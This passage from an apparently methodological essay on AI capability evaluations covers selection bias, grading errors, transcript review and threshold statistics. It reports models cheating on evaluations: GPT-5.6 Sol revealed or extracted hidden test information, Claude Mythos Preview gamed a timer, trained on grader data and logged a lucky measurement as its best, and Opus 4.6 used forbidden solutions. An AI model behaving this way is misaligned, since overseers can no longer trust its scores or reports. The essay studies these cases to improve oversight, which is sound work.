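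The evaluator should report the new runs separately, because combining all 250 runs would give 33% and bring back part of the bias. They should also decide beforehand how many finalists to rerun, because rerunning configurations until one does well is selecting on luck again. Rerunning three finalists 200 times each and reporting the highest new score adds much less bias. If all three have a true rate of 30%, that score will average about 33%.

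New runs on the same tasks remove the luck of the first runs, but a prompt may also have won because it happened to suit those tasks. Removing that advantage requires new tasks, which can take a lot of work because somebody has to build and check each new simulated network. If the claim concerns only one network, new runs on it are enough.

**Splitting the tasks in advance.** An evaluator who has set aside a test set, as METR recommends, can score the winner on it without building new tasks. This leaves fewer tasks and runs for the search, but the winner can still be almost as good. Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 runs and the true rates differ as in the second version of the example. Using all 1,000 for the search gives a winner with a true rate of about 46%. Using 800 for the search and 200 for the final score lowers the winner's true rate by less than one percentage point and gives an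 unbiased estimate of it. Splitting is much less attractive with only a dozen tasks, because both parts may be too small to represent the threat.

The test set also loses its value if the evaluator uses it repeatedly. An evaluator who sees a disappointing test score, changes the prompt and tests again has started to use the test set to choose a prompt.

**Shrinking the scores.** This method pulls each score towards the average of all the configurations. If m is that average and s is a configuration's score, the corrected score is

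m + B × (s − m), where B = 1 − (variance expected from luck) / (observed variance of the scores).

If the formula gives a negative B, the evaluator sets it to 0. When all 20 configurations have the same true rate, their scores vary about as much as they would by chance, so B is close to 0 and every corrected score is close to 30%. When the true rates differ as in the second version, B is about 0.7, and the correction lowers the winner's score from 52% to about 46%.

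Shrinkage needs no extra runs, but it can greatly understate a large improvement. Suppose each of 20 configurations gets only ten runs, and one new scaffold succeeds 80% of the time while the others succeed 30% of the time. With typical results, the formula would shrink the new scaffold's score from 80% to about 50%, because the formula assumes that the true rates follow a bell curve and these don't. The method suits a set of reworded prompts better than a set that includes a completely new scaffold. A developer who wants a low score could also add several bad prompts to pull the average down.

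**Resampling the whole selection.** The evaluator can also estimate the bias from the existing runs with a bootstrap. For each configuration, a program draws 50 results at random from the original 50, allowing repeats. It then takes the highest resampled score and subtracts the same configuration's original score. The evaluator repeats this at least a thousand times and subtracts the average difference from the original highest score. Resampling only the original winner's runs would miss the bias because it wouldn't repeat the choice among configurations.

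This correction is too weak when the configurations have the same true rate. The bootstrap treats the original scores as the true rates, so it starts from configurations that seem to differ. In the example, it removes only about 70% of the bias and leaves an estimate of 34%.

To avoid selection bias, an evaluator can choose the winner on a random half of each configuration's runs and score it on the other half, then repeat the split many times and average the results. The estimate is slightly too low when the configurations differ, because choosing from half of the runs is a less reliable way to find a good configuration than choosing from all of them.

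Kostiuk and Enevoldsen resampled both tasks and prompts 1,000 times to see how stable their rankings were. In their main analysis, one BGE model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the other models kept their default prompts. In the resampled rankings, the same change improved its average rank only from 4.1 to 3.9. The main analysis alone would have overstated how much the model could gain from better prompts.

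An evaluator can report the full distribution by publishing every configuration's score and the number of runs behind it, which requires no extra runs. In the example with equal configurations, the scores would typically range from about 18% to 42%, and a reader could work out that luck alone produces a range that wide. But the median over all the prompts is a poor summary of the danger, because an attacker who can test prompts will use the best one they find.

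Readers need to know about every configuration tested, because trying many of them can produce a false finding. Baumann and colleagues tested claims about differences between groups of texts, such as the manifestos of two parties. In 94.4% of the cases where the correct labels showed no statistically significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt showed one. With only the seven best models, this still happened in 69.7% of cases. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose their configurations in advance and report every combination they test. Singh and colleagues likewise want Chatbot Arena to publish the score of every version a developer submits, and suggest a limit of three private versions at a time. Such reporting rules work only if every test is disclosed, which outsiders can't easily check when a developer runs the tests on its own computers.

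## Checking the runs that produced the highest score

Corrections for luck assume that every recorded success is real. But the grader, meaning the program, model or person that scores each run, can make a mistake, and a model can guess the right answer or cheat. One false success can determine the highest score while barely changing the average. If a model fails the hacking task 100 times and the grader wrongly passes one of those runs, the measured success rate rises only from 0% to 1%, but the task is recorded as solved when only the best run counts.

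Even people who take the highest score as the model's capability have no reason to count a success that came from a grading error, because the error wouldn't help an attacker break into a real company's network.

### Grading errors and guesses

Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed runs and its errors are independent. A model that can't do the task at all then has a 10% chance of at least one false success in ten attempts, and a 63% chance in 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). These errors make even a harmless model hard to clear. An evaluator needs 285 runs in a row graded as failures to show that an attacker's ten attempts are unlikely to succeed, but a model with no ability would get through that many without a false success only about 6% of the time.

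An accepted run is also more likely to be a false success when real successes are rare. If the model truly succeeds in 10% of its runs, about 8% of the accepted runs are false successes, but if it truly succeeds in only 0.1%, about 91% are.

Grading errors tend to cluster on tasks with poor tests. Suppose the 1% average comes entirely from one task in twenty, where the grader accepts 20% of failed attempts. A model with no ability would then show a false success within 100 attempts on about 5% of the tasks, instead of the 63% expected if errors were spread evenly. On the badly graded tasks, it would do so almost every time the evaluator repeated the 100 attempts. More runs wouldn't expose this error, but reading one of the accepted runs probably would.

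*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined this problem in programming tasks, where a program with a subtle bug can pass the unit tests. More wrong programs passed when the model was weaker, mainly on tasks with poor tests. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to harder ones, where false successes are more likely. If accepting a faulty program is harmful, extra attempts soon bring little benefit and can even make the overall outcome worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed that less accurate models have higher rates of false successes, both on versions of the same problems with more tests and on one new set of programming problems.

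Graders also reject correct work. If the errors are random, repeated attempts make up for most of them. For example, a grader that rejects 20% of real successes lowers the pass@10 of a model with a 10% success rate only from 65% to 57%. But if a grader rejects every correct solution to a task, more attempts won't help, and a dangerous model can look safe. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of programming tasks that found 28 faults in the graders. Of these, 24 caused graders to reject correct work and 2 caused them to accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model.

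The more serious of the two wrong acceptances was in a task to simulate fluid flow. The grader gave full marks to a 134-line program that didn't simulate anything. The program calculated its answers from formulas in the task's specification and fixed one of the graded quantities at zero. The three strongest models had written real simulations, but you couldn't tell this from their scores, because a program could get full marks without simulating the flow.

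Guessing can affect a maximum even more than grading errors do. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 25% chance of being right on each attempt, and a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.75¹⁰). On a test of 100 such questions, it would average about 25 correct answers per attempt, but it would get about 94 questions right at least once in ten attempts, for a pass@10 of about 94%. The evaluator can still compare the average with the 25 expected from chance, but can learn almost nothing from pass@10.

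Questions without listed options are harder to answer correctly by guessing, but a very large number of attempts can still produce a correct guess. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) collected 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found that the correct answer appeared only rarely on many of them. If an answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing would almost certainly hit it within 10,000 attempts.

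A guess should still count as a success if a real attacker could make it too. If a model gets into a system by trying four-digit codes, and the real system wouldn't limit the number of tries either, the attack works.

### METR's rules for failures and successes

METR's guidelines for the search also cover runs that failed or succeeded for the wrong reason. They divide failures into three types.

| Type of failure | Example | What the evaluator does on the test set |
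|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to the model's underlying ability | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off the instructions | Fix the cause and rerun, correct the problem by hand and let the run continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a tricky technical concept | Leave the run as a failure |
| Trade-off: easy to fix for this task, but the fix could cause problems on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat the failure as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and count any that remain as real |

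Telling spurious failures from real ones requires judgement. METR suggests that if a spurious failure comes from the model's habits, an attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to notice and correct it. The failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are.

METR is much stricter about spurious successes. It recommends changing a task and rerunning it only if a clear bug made the task differ from its specification, or if a new test with humans shows that the task has become significantly easier. An evaluator who suspects that the model memorised a solution can't exclude the task because of an unexpectedly high score alone, but needs specific evidence, such as long word-for-word quotations from an existing solution.

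METR also has a general rule that evaluators must not use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the total score. It treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation, because a developer who wants to avoid stronger safeguards benefits from a low score, and a motivated reader can find something odd in almost any transcript. Suppose a model with a 10% success rate succeeds once in ten runs. If the developer decides that the success looks like a fluke and reruns only that attempt, the success will disappear 90% of the time.

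One objection is that this rule overestimates capability, because an evaluator who checks only the failures for reasons to rerun them gives the model extra attempts. If a model has a 10% success rate and the evaluator reruns a third of its failures, the measured rate will average 13%, and pass@10 will rise from 65% to 75%. Counting spurious failures as successes can inflate the rate much more. Suppose a model refuses in four of ten runs and succeeds in one of the other six. Counting the refusals as successes gives 50%, whereas stopping the refusals and rerunning those attempts would probably give a rate closer to 17%.

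Evaluators can avoid part of this error by checking every run for crashes and refusals before they see its score, then rerunning all those affected. The rest comes from deliberately preferring false alarms to missed alarms. That preference is reasonable when a developer claims that a model is below a threshold, since the developer should have to prove it. It is a poor basis for comparing two models or for showing that a model has reached a threshold, because it could produce the result by itself.

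METR also lists warning signs, such as scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point task. The average is 3.3 and the maximum is 9, and which better describes the model depends on what caused the spread. The model is probably better than its average suggests if the agent crashed in the low-scoring runs, and probably worse if it guessed luckily in the two high-scoring ones. The instructions may also have two reasonable interpretations, only one of which earns marks. Or the model may be unreliable, in which case an attacker who can recognise a good result would get the 9 by trying six times. To find the cause, the evaluator has to read both the best and the worst runs.

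### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that its time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

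METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave an estimate of more than 270 hours, far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

Each method relies on a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Any cheating METR missed, however, would raise the estimate. Excluding the runs assumes the model cheated about equally on tasks it could and couldn't do, and it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with software work it didn't do. Finding a way to read hidden files shows some hacking skill, so a team that tests for dangerous hacking should keep such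 transcripts even if they don't count towards the software score.

METR's normal practice lowers the score but is consistent with its earlier rule about discretion, because METR applies a standing rule to every run in which it detects cheating instead of picking particular successes to remove. People still have to decide what counts as cheating, and here those decisions could change the estimate more than twentyfold.

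METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, and that it didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. The judgement is reasonable, but it depends partly on the trend continuing and on OpenAI's own figures. A more direct test would be to close the loopholes, state clearly which methods are forbidden and run the tasks again. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat.

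### Exclusions in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic found two new kinds of cheating when it tested Claude Mythos Preview on AI research tasks. Asked to speed up the training of a small language model, Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured little more than looking up the result. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's scoring data and trained its model on them.

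Anthropic checked all transcripts for cheating, refusals and technical faults, and excluded every trial that failed these checks from the final scores. People also reviewed every trial with a maximum score. This is a sensible use of their time because a maximum depends only on the top trial. Exclusions affect a maximum less than they affect METR's time horizon. On a graded task with a standard deviation of 10 points, removing 5 of 30 runs lowers the expected best score by less than one point, provided the excluded runs would otherwise have been typical.

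Anthropic's note on the exclusions doesn't give the number of trials removed, so readers can't judge how the exclusions affected the average scores, such as the 52-fold speed-up in the training task. These scores mattered little, however, because Mythos Preview and the models just before it had already scored too high for the tasks to show that they were safe, and Anthropic didn't use the results to decide whether Mythos Preview had reached its threshold.

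The system card also gives an example of a model recording a lucky measurement as its best result. A user had asked Mythos Preview to make a program faster. After finishing the real improvements, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which measured the same code again. In its notes, it gave the typical time as about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a result of 7.473 as a new best, describing it as "same code, lucky measurement". Selection bias can therefore affect even a single run if evaluators accept the model's own report of its best result. They can avoid this by measuring the final program again themselves.

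Marking a suspect success wrong without rerunning the question can also make a score too low. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that a model answers by searching the web. A month after publishing its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran an improved cheating check on the best single-agent configuration and found three more answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. It marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent configuration, the check flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the pages that had leaked the answers and reran those questions, and the model still got 8 of the 11 right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%.

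Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring of the single-agent configurations. It did the same in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where re-marking nine answers as wrong lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. Corrections this small will rarely change which configuration is best, but larger ones could. Suppose three configurations score 52%, 49% and 45%, and checking lowers the first to 47%. The second now has the highest score, but nobody has checked it. If checking lowers it to 48%, the evaluator can stop, because removing false successes can't raise the third configuration's score above 45%.

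Anthropic found grading failures and broken task rules in its AI research tests of Opus 4.6. It thought these problems didn't change the overall picture, partly because it ran 30 trials of every test and reported the highest score for most of them. Reporting the highest score limits the effect of spurious failures, because the best of 20 working runs is usually almost as good as the best of 30, but a single false success can set the maximum. The same review found that Opus 4.6 had consistently used forbidden solutions in two parts of a test on speeding up low-level code. Anthropic also argued, more convincingly, that it hadn't relied on these automated tests to conclude that the model was below the threshold.

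### Correct answers reached by shortcuts

A model can also get the right answer without cheating or breaking any stated rule, but in a way that doesn't show the ability the evaluator wants to measure. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, using difficult science and mathematics questions. One question asked for the six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model estimated how large the primes must be and tested nearby numbers until it found them. It got full marks without using the number theory that the question was meant to test.

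Ren and colleagues had experts label 300 solutions, then used these labels to build a judge from three AI models. The judge classed 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's credited answers as shortcuts, and 44.1% of GPT-4.1's. Shortcuts were also more common on harder questions, making up 2.2% of all solutions to textbook problems and 37.4% of solutions to the hardest set.

The researchers then gave three models stricter prompts that discouraged shortcuts and allowed them to say that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest prompt, credited accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the questions. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the lost accuracy had not reflected real reasoning ability.

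By their figures, about 4.8 of the 8.2 points lost came from shortcuts and 3.4 from answers that the judge would have accepted as properly derived. A developer who used such a prompt to show that a model is below a threshold would therefore remove some real ability from the score along with the shortcuts. It is safer to test with the ordinary prompt and examine afterwards how the model reached its answers.

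Whether a shortcut should count depends on the threat. Someone who needs the six primes gets them whatever method the model used. But the same answer is weak evidence that the model could solve a new problem where guesses can't easily be checked.

### A procedure for reading transcripts

Ten runs on each of 40 unseen tasks produce 400 transcripts, each of which may record hours of work. METR wants evaluators to read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and write down why the model failed. Anthropic's human review of Mythos Preview covered the trials with maximum scores. A claim that a model is below a threshold needs both kinds of review, because a spurious failure can hide a dangerous capability and a false success can make the model appear to have one. People should read at least the highest-scoring run of every configuration that might be reported as the best, and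 every success on a task that the model usually fails.

If there are too many other transcripts for people to read, an AI model can read them all and flag suspicious ones for them to check. Anthropic did this for web-search runs on another benchmark. People should also read a random sample of the successes that the model did not flag. If they read 59 and find no false ones, they can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the unflagged successes are false.

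The AI judge shouldn't make the final decision. Ren and colleagues' judge missed 39% of the shortcuts experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions experts considered sound. The model under test shouldn't do the flagging either, and Ren and colleagues never let a model judge its own solutions. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for evaluating Opus 4.6, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the results.

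Two people should read each flagged transcript independently, ideally without knowing how their decision would affect the developer's claim. METR suggests that a third party could review how the evaluators classified the failures, and the same reviewer could check any successes they removed. If the readers still disagree, the run should count against whoever is making the claim. It counts as a success if the developer says the model is below the threshold, and as a failure if someone says the model has reached it.

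When the readers confirm a bug or loophole, the evaluator should fix it and rerun every attempt at that task, in every configuration they are comparing. Rerunning only the suspicious successes could lower the score by chance, and the fault may have affected the failures too. These reruns repair the test and are separate from any fresh runs used to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold.

For each run whose score changes, the record should give the original score, the new score, the evidence, the names of those who made the decision and whether they repeated the run. The evaluator should also calculate the overall score three ways, counting the disputed runs as failures, leaving them out and counting them as successes, as METR did for Sol. Suppose a model succeeds in 24 of its 400 runs, but used a forbidden password file in 6 of those 24. Its success rate is 4.5% if the six runs count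 as failures, 4.6% if they are left out and 6% if they count as successes. If those six runs were the only successes on three of the nine tasks the model appeared to solve, removing them reduces the number of solved tasks from nine to six.

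## Deciding whether the threshold has been reached

After checking the runs, evaluators must decide what the number of successes in each configuration shows about the threshold. A threshold such as "can complete the attack without human help" needs no statistics, because one verified success meets it. But many thresholds concern how often a model succeeds, and a score can then fall above or below the threshold by luck. Suppose the threshold in the hacking case is a success rate of 20% per run.

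The evaluator can claim either that at least one configuration has a true success rate above the 20% threshold or that every configuration has a true rate below it. The evaluator has to correct for the number of configurations only when making the first claim.

### Why only one claim needs a correction

To test whether a configuration exceeds 20%, the evaluator assumes that its true rate is at most 20% and calculates the probability of getting a count at least as high as the one observed by luck. If that probability is 5% or less, the evaluator concludes that the configuration exceeds the threshold. For a configuration just below the threshold, this test gives a false alarm up to 5% of the time.

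If the evaluator tests 20 such configurations independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (Rubin, 2026) gives the same figure for a researcher who runs 20 tests and reports only the significant one.

The Bonferroni correction solves this problem by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Suppose none of m configurations exceeds the threshold, and each test has a false alarm rate of at most 5%/m. The chance of at least one false alarm is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, which is at most m × 5%/m = 5%. This holds even if the tests aren't independent.

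For the below-threshold claim, the evaluator tests each configuration in the other direction. A configuration passes if, assuming its true rate is at least 20%, a count as low as the one observed would occur by chance no more than 5% of the time. The evaluator makes the claim only if every configuration passes.

Suppose the claim is false, so some configuration A has a true rate of 20% or more. The evaluator can make the false claim only if A passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The chance of a false claim is therefore at most 5%, however many other configurations there are and however their results are related.

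Statisticians call this the intersection-union test. Berger proved the result for quality control in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980; journal version 1982). One of his examples is upholstery fabric, which must meet separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. A buyer who tests each property at 5% and accepts only fabric that passes every test will accept substandard fabric at most 5% of the time.

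Berger also showed that this risk is greatest, approaching the full 5%, when one property just fails its standard and all the others are very good. The same pattern is plausible for AI models, where one scaffold may work while the others are useless.

A threshold policy applies to the model and takes effect if any configuration exceeds the threshold, so evaluators who test many configurations need to correct for the number of tests. Rubin argues that researchers don't need this correction when they make a claim about one named hypothesis, because they have only one chance of being wrong about it, whatever else they tested. On this view, an evaluator could use the ordinary 5% test to report that the thirteenth of 20 configurations exceeds the threshold. But Rubin agrees that a claim about "at least one" member of a group needs the correction, and the policy depends on a claim of that kind.

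A claim needs a correction if it concerns at least one configuration rather than all of them, whether it puts the rate above or below the threshold. A developer who looks for one safe configuration to release is making such a claim about low rates. If five configurations are all exactly at the threshold and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will pass.

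In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) looked for safeguards for AI biology assistants that interfere with at most 20% of legitimate questions. He applied the Bonferroni correction because he was choosing a passing configuration from six. Two passed, but neither met the 20% limit on 104 new harmless questions, each paired with a harmful version. The upper bounds on their interference rates were 52% and 41%. The correction accounts for luck within one set of questions, but it can't show that the result will hold for a different set.

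### Why a highest score below the line is not enough

A developer who skips these tests and calls a model safe because its highest score was below the threshold may wrongly clear a model that has reached it. Suppose the threshold is 20%, the best configuration has a true success rate of exactly 20%, the others never succeed, and each gets ten runs. The highest score is below 20% if the best configuration has no successes, which happens 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time, or exactly one, which happens 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 27% of the time. The developer would therefore clear the model 38% of the time, compared with at most 5% using the intersection-union test.

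More runs make this error slightly more common. A configuration with a true rate of 20% scores below the threshold in 44% of tests with 50 runs and about 48% of tests with 500. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, studied a similar rule that manufacturers use to approve production processes. They proved that if a process is exactly at the threshold, the chance of approval approaches 50% as the sample grows.

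More runs help when the true rate is further from the 20% threshold. A configuration with a true rate of 30% scores below 20% in 15% of tests with ten runs, but in only 4% of tests with 50. The rule fails for models near the threshold because it doesn't allow for chance variation in the score.

Ten runs are too few to support a claim that the model is below the threshold here, even if it fails all of them. The evaluator would need at least 14 runs without a success.

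### Five configurations

Suppose the evaluator chose five configurations in advance and gives each one 50 independent runs. A configuration with a true rate of 20% succeeds five times or fewer in 4.8% of such tests, and six times or fewer in 10.3%. The evaluator can therefore make the below-threshold claim only if every configuration succeeds at most five times.

For the above-threshold claim, the Bonferroni correction allows each configuration a false alarm rate of 1%. A configuration with a true success rate of 20% succeeds at least 17 times in 1.4% of tests and at least 18 times in 0.6%, so the evaluator needs at least 18 successes from one configuration. Without the correction, 16 would be enough, but five configurations just below the threshold would produce at least one false alarm about 15% of the time.

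If the highest-scoring configuration has between 6 and 17 successes (12% to 34%), the data are not enough to conclude whether the model is above or below the threshold.

The table shows how often the evaluator would reach each verdict for several sets of true success rates.

| True success rates | Below threshold | Undecided | Above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five at 5% | 82% | 18% | 0% |
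| All five at 10% | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| One at 20%, four at 5% | 4% | 95% | 1% |
| One at 30%, four at 5% | 0% | 78% | 22% |
| One at 40%, four at 5% | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| All five at 30% | 0% | 29% | 71% |

The below-threshold test needs no correction for false claims, but it becomes harder to pass as the number of configurations grows. A configuration with a true rate of 5% passes 96% of the time. Five such configurations all pass 82% of the time, and 20 all pass only 46% of the time. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) covers the same problem in tests of new product features. When every test must succeed, the researcher can keep the 5% significance level but has to make each test more likely to detect that its standard has been met. For a safety evaluator, this means running each configuration more times.

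The rule can also give a developer an incentive to test fewer configurations. Testing only 5 of the 20 would raise the chance of clearing the model from 46% to 82%, but the claim would then cover only those five. Listing the configurations before testing makes it harder to hide that some were left out.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes a similar three-way decision for software that detects objects from a vehicle's laser scanner. The software meets its target if the upper confidence bound on its error rate is within the limit, and fails if the lower bound is above the limit. Otherwise, the result is "not determined", and the error rate may still be too high. The paper also recommends dividing the permitted probability of a false conclusion by the number of results when a safety argument relies on several of them. An evaluator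 should do this to claim separately that configurations A, C and D are each below the threshold after B and E have failed. The correction is unnecessary if the evaluator makes a single claim about all five configurations, and makes it only if all five pass.

### What a policy can do in the gap

If a result falls in the gap, a developer can accurately report that the model "does not significantly exceed the threshold", but this is weak evidence that the model is below it. When one configuration has a true rate of 30%, the evaluator fails to show that it exceeds 20% in 78% of tests.

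*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point about studies of whether AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. It recommends that researchers claim safety only when they can show that the effect is smaller than a limit set in advance, and that they recruit enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a concern. Many published studies fall well short of this. Two of them found no significant difference, but neither result shows that the model tested is safe. One, by Anthropic, had only eight participants in each group. In the other, people who used Claude Sonnet 4 to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 1.7 times as high as those without it.

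The paper also warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks, and that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. It suggests that researchers report corrected and uncorrected results together. In the example, a configuration with 16 or 17 successes would pass the uncorrected test but fail the corrected one. That result is a good reason for caution, though it doesn't prove that the model exceeds the threshold.

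A policy can treat every undecided model as dangerous until further tests clear it. Whether this is sensible depends on how much damage each of the two possible errors would do. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 20 times as much damage as putting unnecessary safeguards on a safe one. Treating the model as dangerous then leads to less expected damage whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds one in 21, or about 5%. Few evaluators could honestly put the probability lower than that after an undecided result.

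The objection to this default is that it would restrict many harmless models. In the example, it would fail 91% of the time to clear a model whose five configurations all have true rates of 10%, half the threshold. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that overly strict evaluations can needlessly limit a model's development and use, and can also lead people to lose trust in evaluations, which does harm when a real risk appears.

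More runs can reduce these false alarms without raising the risk of a missed alarm. With 150 runs per configuration, a model passes if it has at most 21 successes (14%) in each. The model with true rates of 10% would be cleared about 80% of the time. This takes 750 runs instead of 250, which would be cheap for a short task but would cost $750,000 if each run cost $1,000.

An evaluator can save some of these runs by planning two rounds. Each configuration first gets 50 runs. Because every configuration now has two chances to pass, the evaluator allows a 2.5% error in each round, which lowers the limit for passing the first round from five successes to four. Any configuration with 5 to 17 successes gets 150 fresh runs and passes if at most 20 of them succeed. A configuration at the threshold would pass in either round at most 5% of the time. The model with true rates of 10% would be cleared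 about 81% of the time, after about 680 runs on average.

The plan should also state what happens if the second round is inconclusive. Treating the model as above the threshold then gives the developer a reason to pay for enough runs and the evaluator a reason to stop.

*AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models know current Australian clinical policy, shows why these decisions belong in a plan. A high score is the safe result on this benchmark, and a model passes or fails only if its whole confidence interval lies above or below the 95% threshold. GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 127 of 137 questions correctly (92.7%), with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the verdict was undecided. At the same accuracy, the benchmark would need about 350 questions to show that the model fails.

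The benchmark's developers raised the threshold from 90% to 95% after seeing earlier results, which made it easier to conclude that models fail. They acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they set no maximum number of questions, so checking the result repeatedly as they add questions would increase the risk of a wrong verdict. Raising the threshold did not change the verdict on GPT-6 Astra Pro, because its interval contains both 90% and 95%. Gekker and colleagues recommend agreeing on the threshold when designing the evaluation, so that experts don't argue about it once they know which answer would suit them.

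### The maximum in a safety argument

A safety case needs an upper limit on the model's performance. Redwood Research includes this requirement in its definition of a capability evaluation, which must produce a number that the model's score on some measure of risk won't exceed in a particular deployment. The maximum over configurations is the right quantity for this limit, but the developer has to use the highest true rate, and the highest observed score is only an estimate of it.

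A developer can bound the highest true rate by calculating a 95% upper confidence bound for each configuration and taking the largest. The proof resembles the one for the intersection-union test. The bound for the truly best configuration is at least as high as its true rate 95% of the time. The largest bound can't be lower than this one, so it is also at or above the highest true rate at least 95% of the time. The developer doesn't need to know which configuration is best or to correct for the number of configurations.

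Suppose the five configurations have 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 successes in 50 runs. The highest score is 18%, below the 20% threshold, but the upper bound on that configuration's success rate is about 29%, so the developer can't claim that the best of the five is below the threshold. Subtracting the selection bias from the 18% wouldn't help, because a more accurate estimate of the success rate is still not an upper bound.

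If the threshold concerns an attacker with several attempts, the developer has to compare these bounds with a lower per-run limit. For example, a 20% chance of at least one success in ten attempts corresponds to a success rate of about 2.2% per run.

These bounds cover only the configurations the evaluator tested, so the developer still has to add a safety margin for the others.

The claim can also cover several kinds of danger. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a plan to test whether any new type of misbehaviour would occur above a certain rate after a model's release. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. To limit the total chance of missing any type that occurred above the rate to 5%, they divided the 5% by the maximum number of types they expected, then set the rate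 high enough to meet the resulting limit for each type.

This is stricter than necessary for the claim that no type exceeds the rate, because even if only one type were dangerous, the audit would have only a 5% chance of missing it without the division. But with the stricter version, researchers who find one common type of misbehaviour can still be 95% confident that they haven't missed another.

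### When the developer wants a low score

Selection can also make scores too low, which suits a developer who wants to avoid expensive safeguards. Even an honest team that expects its model to be safe may look hard for faults in a surprising success but accept an expected failure without checking it.

Rerunning only the successes can make a dangerous model pass. Suppose a configuration has a true success rate of 25%, which is above the threshold, and passes if it succeeds in five or fewer of 50 runs. Without reruns, it would pass only 0.7% of the time. If the developer reruns every success once and keeps the second result, a run counts as a success only if the model succeeds twice, which happens 6.25% of the time. The configuration then passes in 91% of tests, even though every recorded result came from a real run.

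Weak elicitation is harder to detect because nobody has to remove anything. If a good scaffold gives a success rate of 30% and a basic one gives 5%, a developer who tests only the basic scaffold will pass 96% of the time, even though the statistics are all correct. Kaur measures how much evidence a failed attempt provides by comparing how often the procedure would succeed on a dangerous model and on a safe one. If it works on 90% of attempts with a dangerous model and 10% with a safe one, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. If the rates are 10% and 5%, a failure cuts those odds by only about 5%.

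A developer can also repeat the whole test until the model passes. Each test has up to a 5% chance of clearing a configuration that is exactly at the threshold. After 20 tests, the chance of at least one pass can reach 64%, the same as the chance of a false alarm when an evaluator tests 20 configurations without a correction.

Drug manufacturers have faced the same temptation, since they may have to discard a batch when a sample from it fails a quality test. BioPharm International describes how some manufacturers tested a batch repeatedly until one sample fell within the permitted range, then accepted the whole batch. This practice, known as "testing into compliance", became a major issue after the US government's 1993 lawsuit against Barr Laboratories. BioPharm International attributes it partly to poor mathematical training and partly to unethical efforts to avoid discarding batches.

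According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance partly to stop laboratories from responding to a bad result only by retesting. The guidance explains how to investigate the cause, first in the laboratory and then, if necessary, in production. The FDA revised the guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production*, in 2022.

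AI evaluators can follow the same principle. If they find no fault behind a high score, they keep the score on record and count it towards the verdict, together with any later runs.

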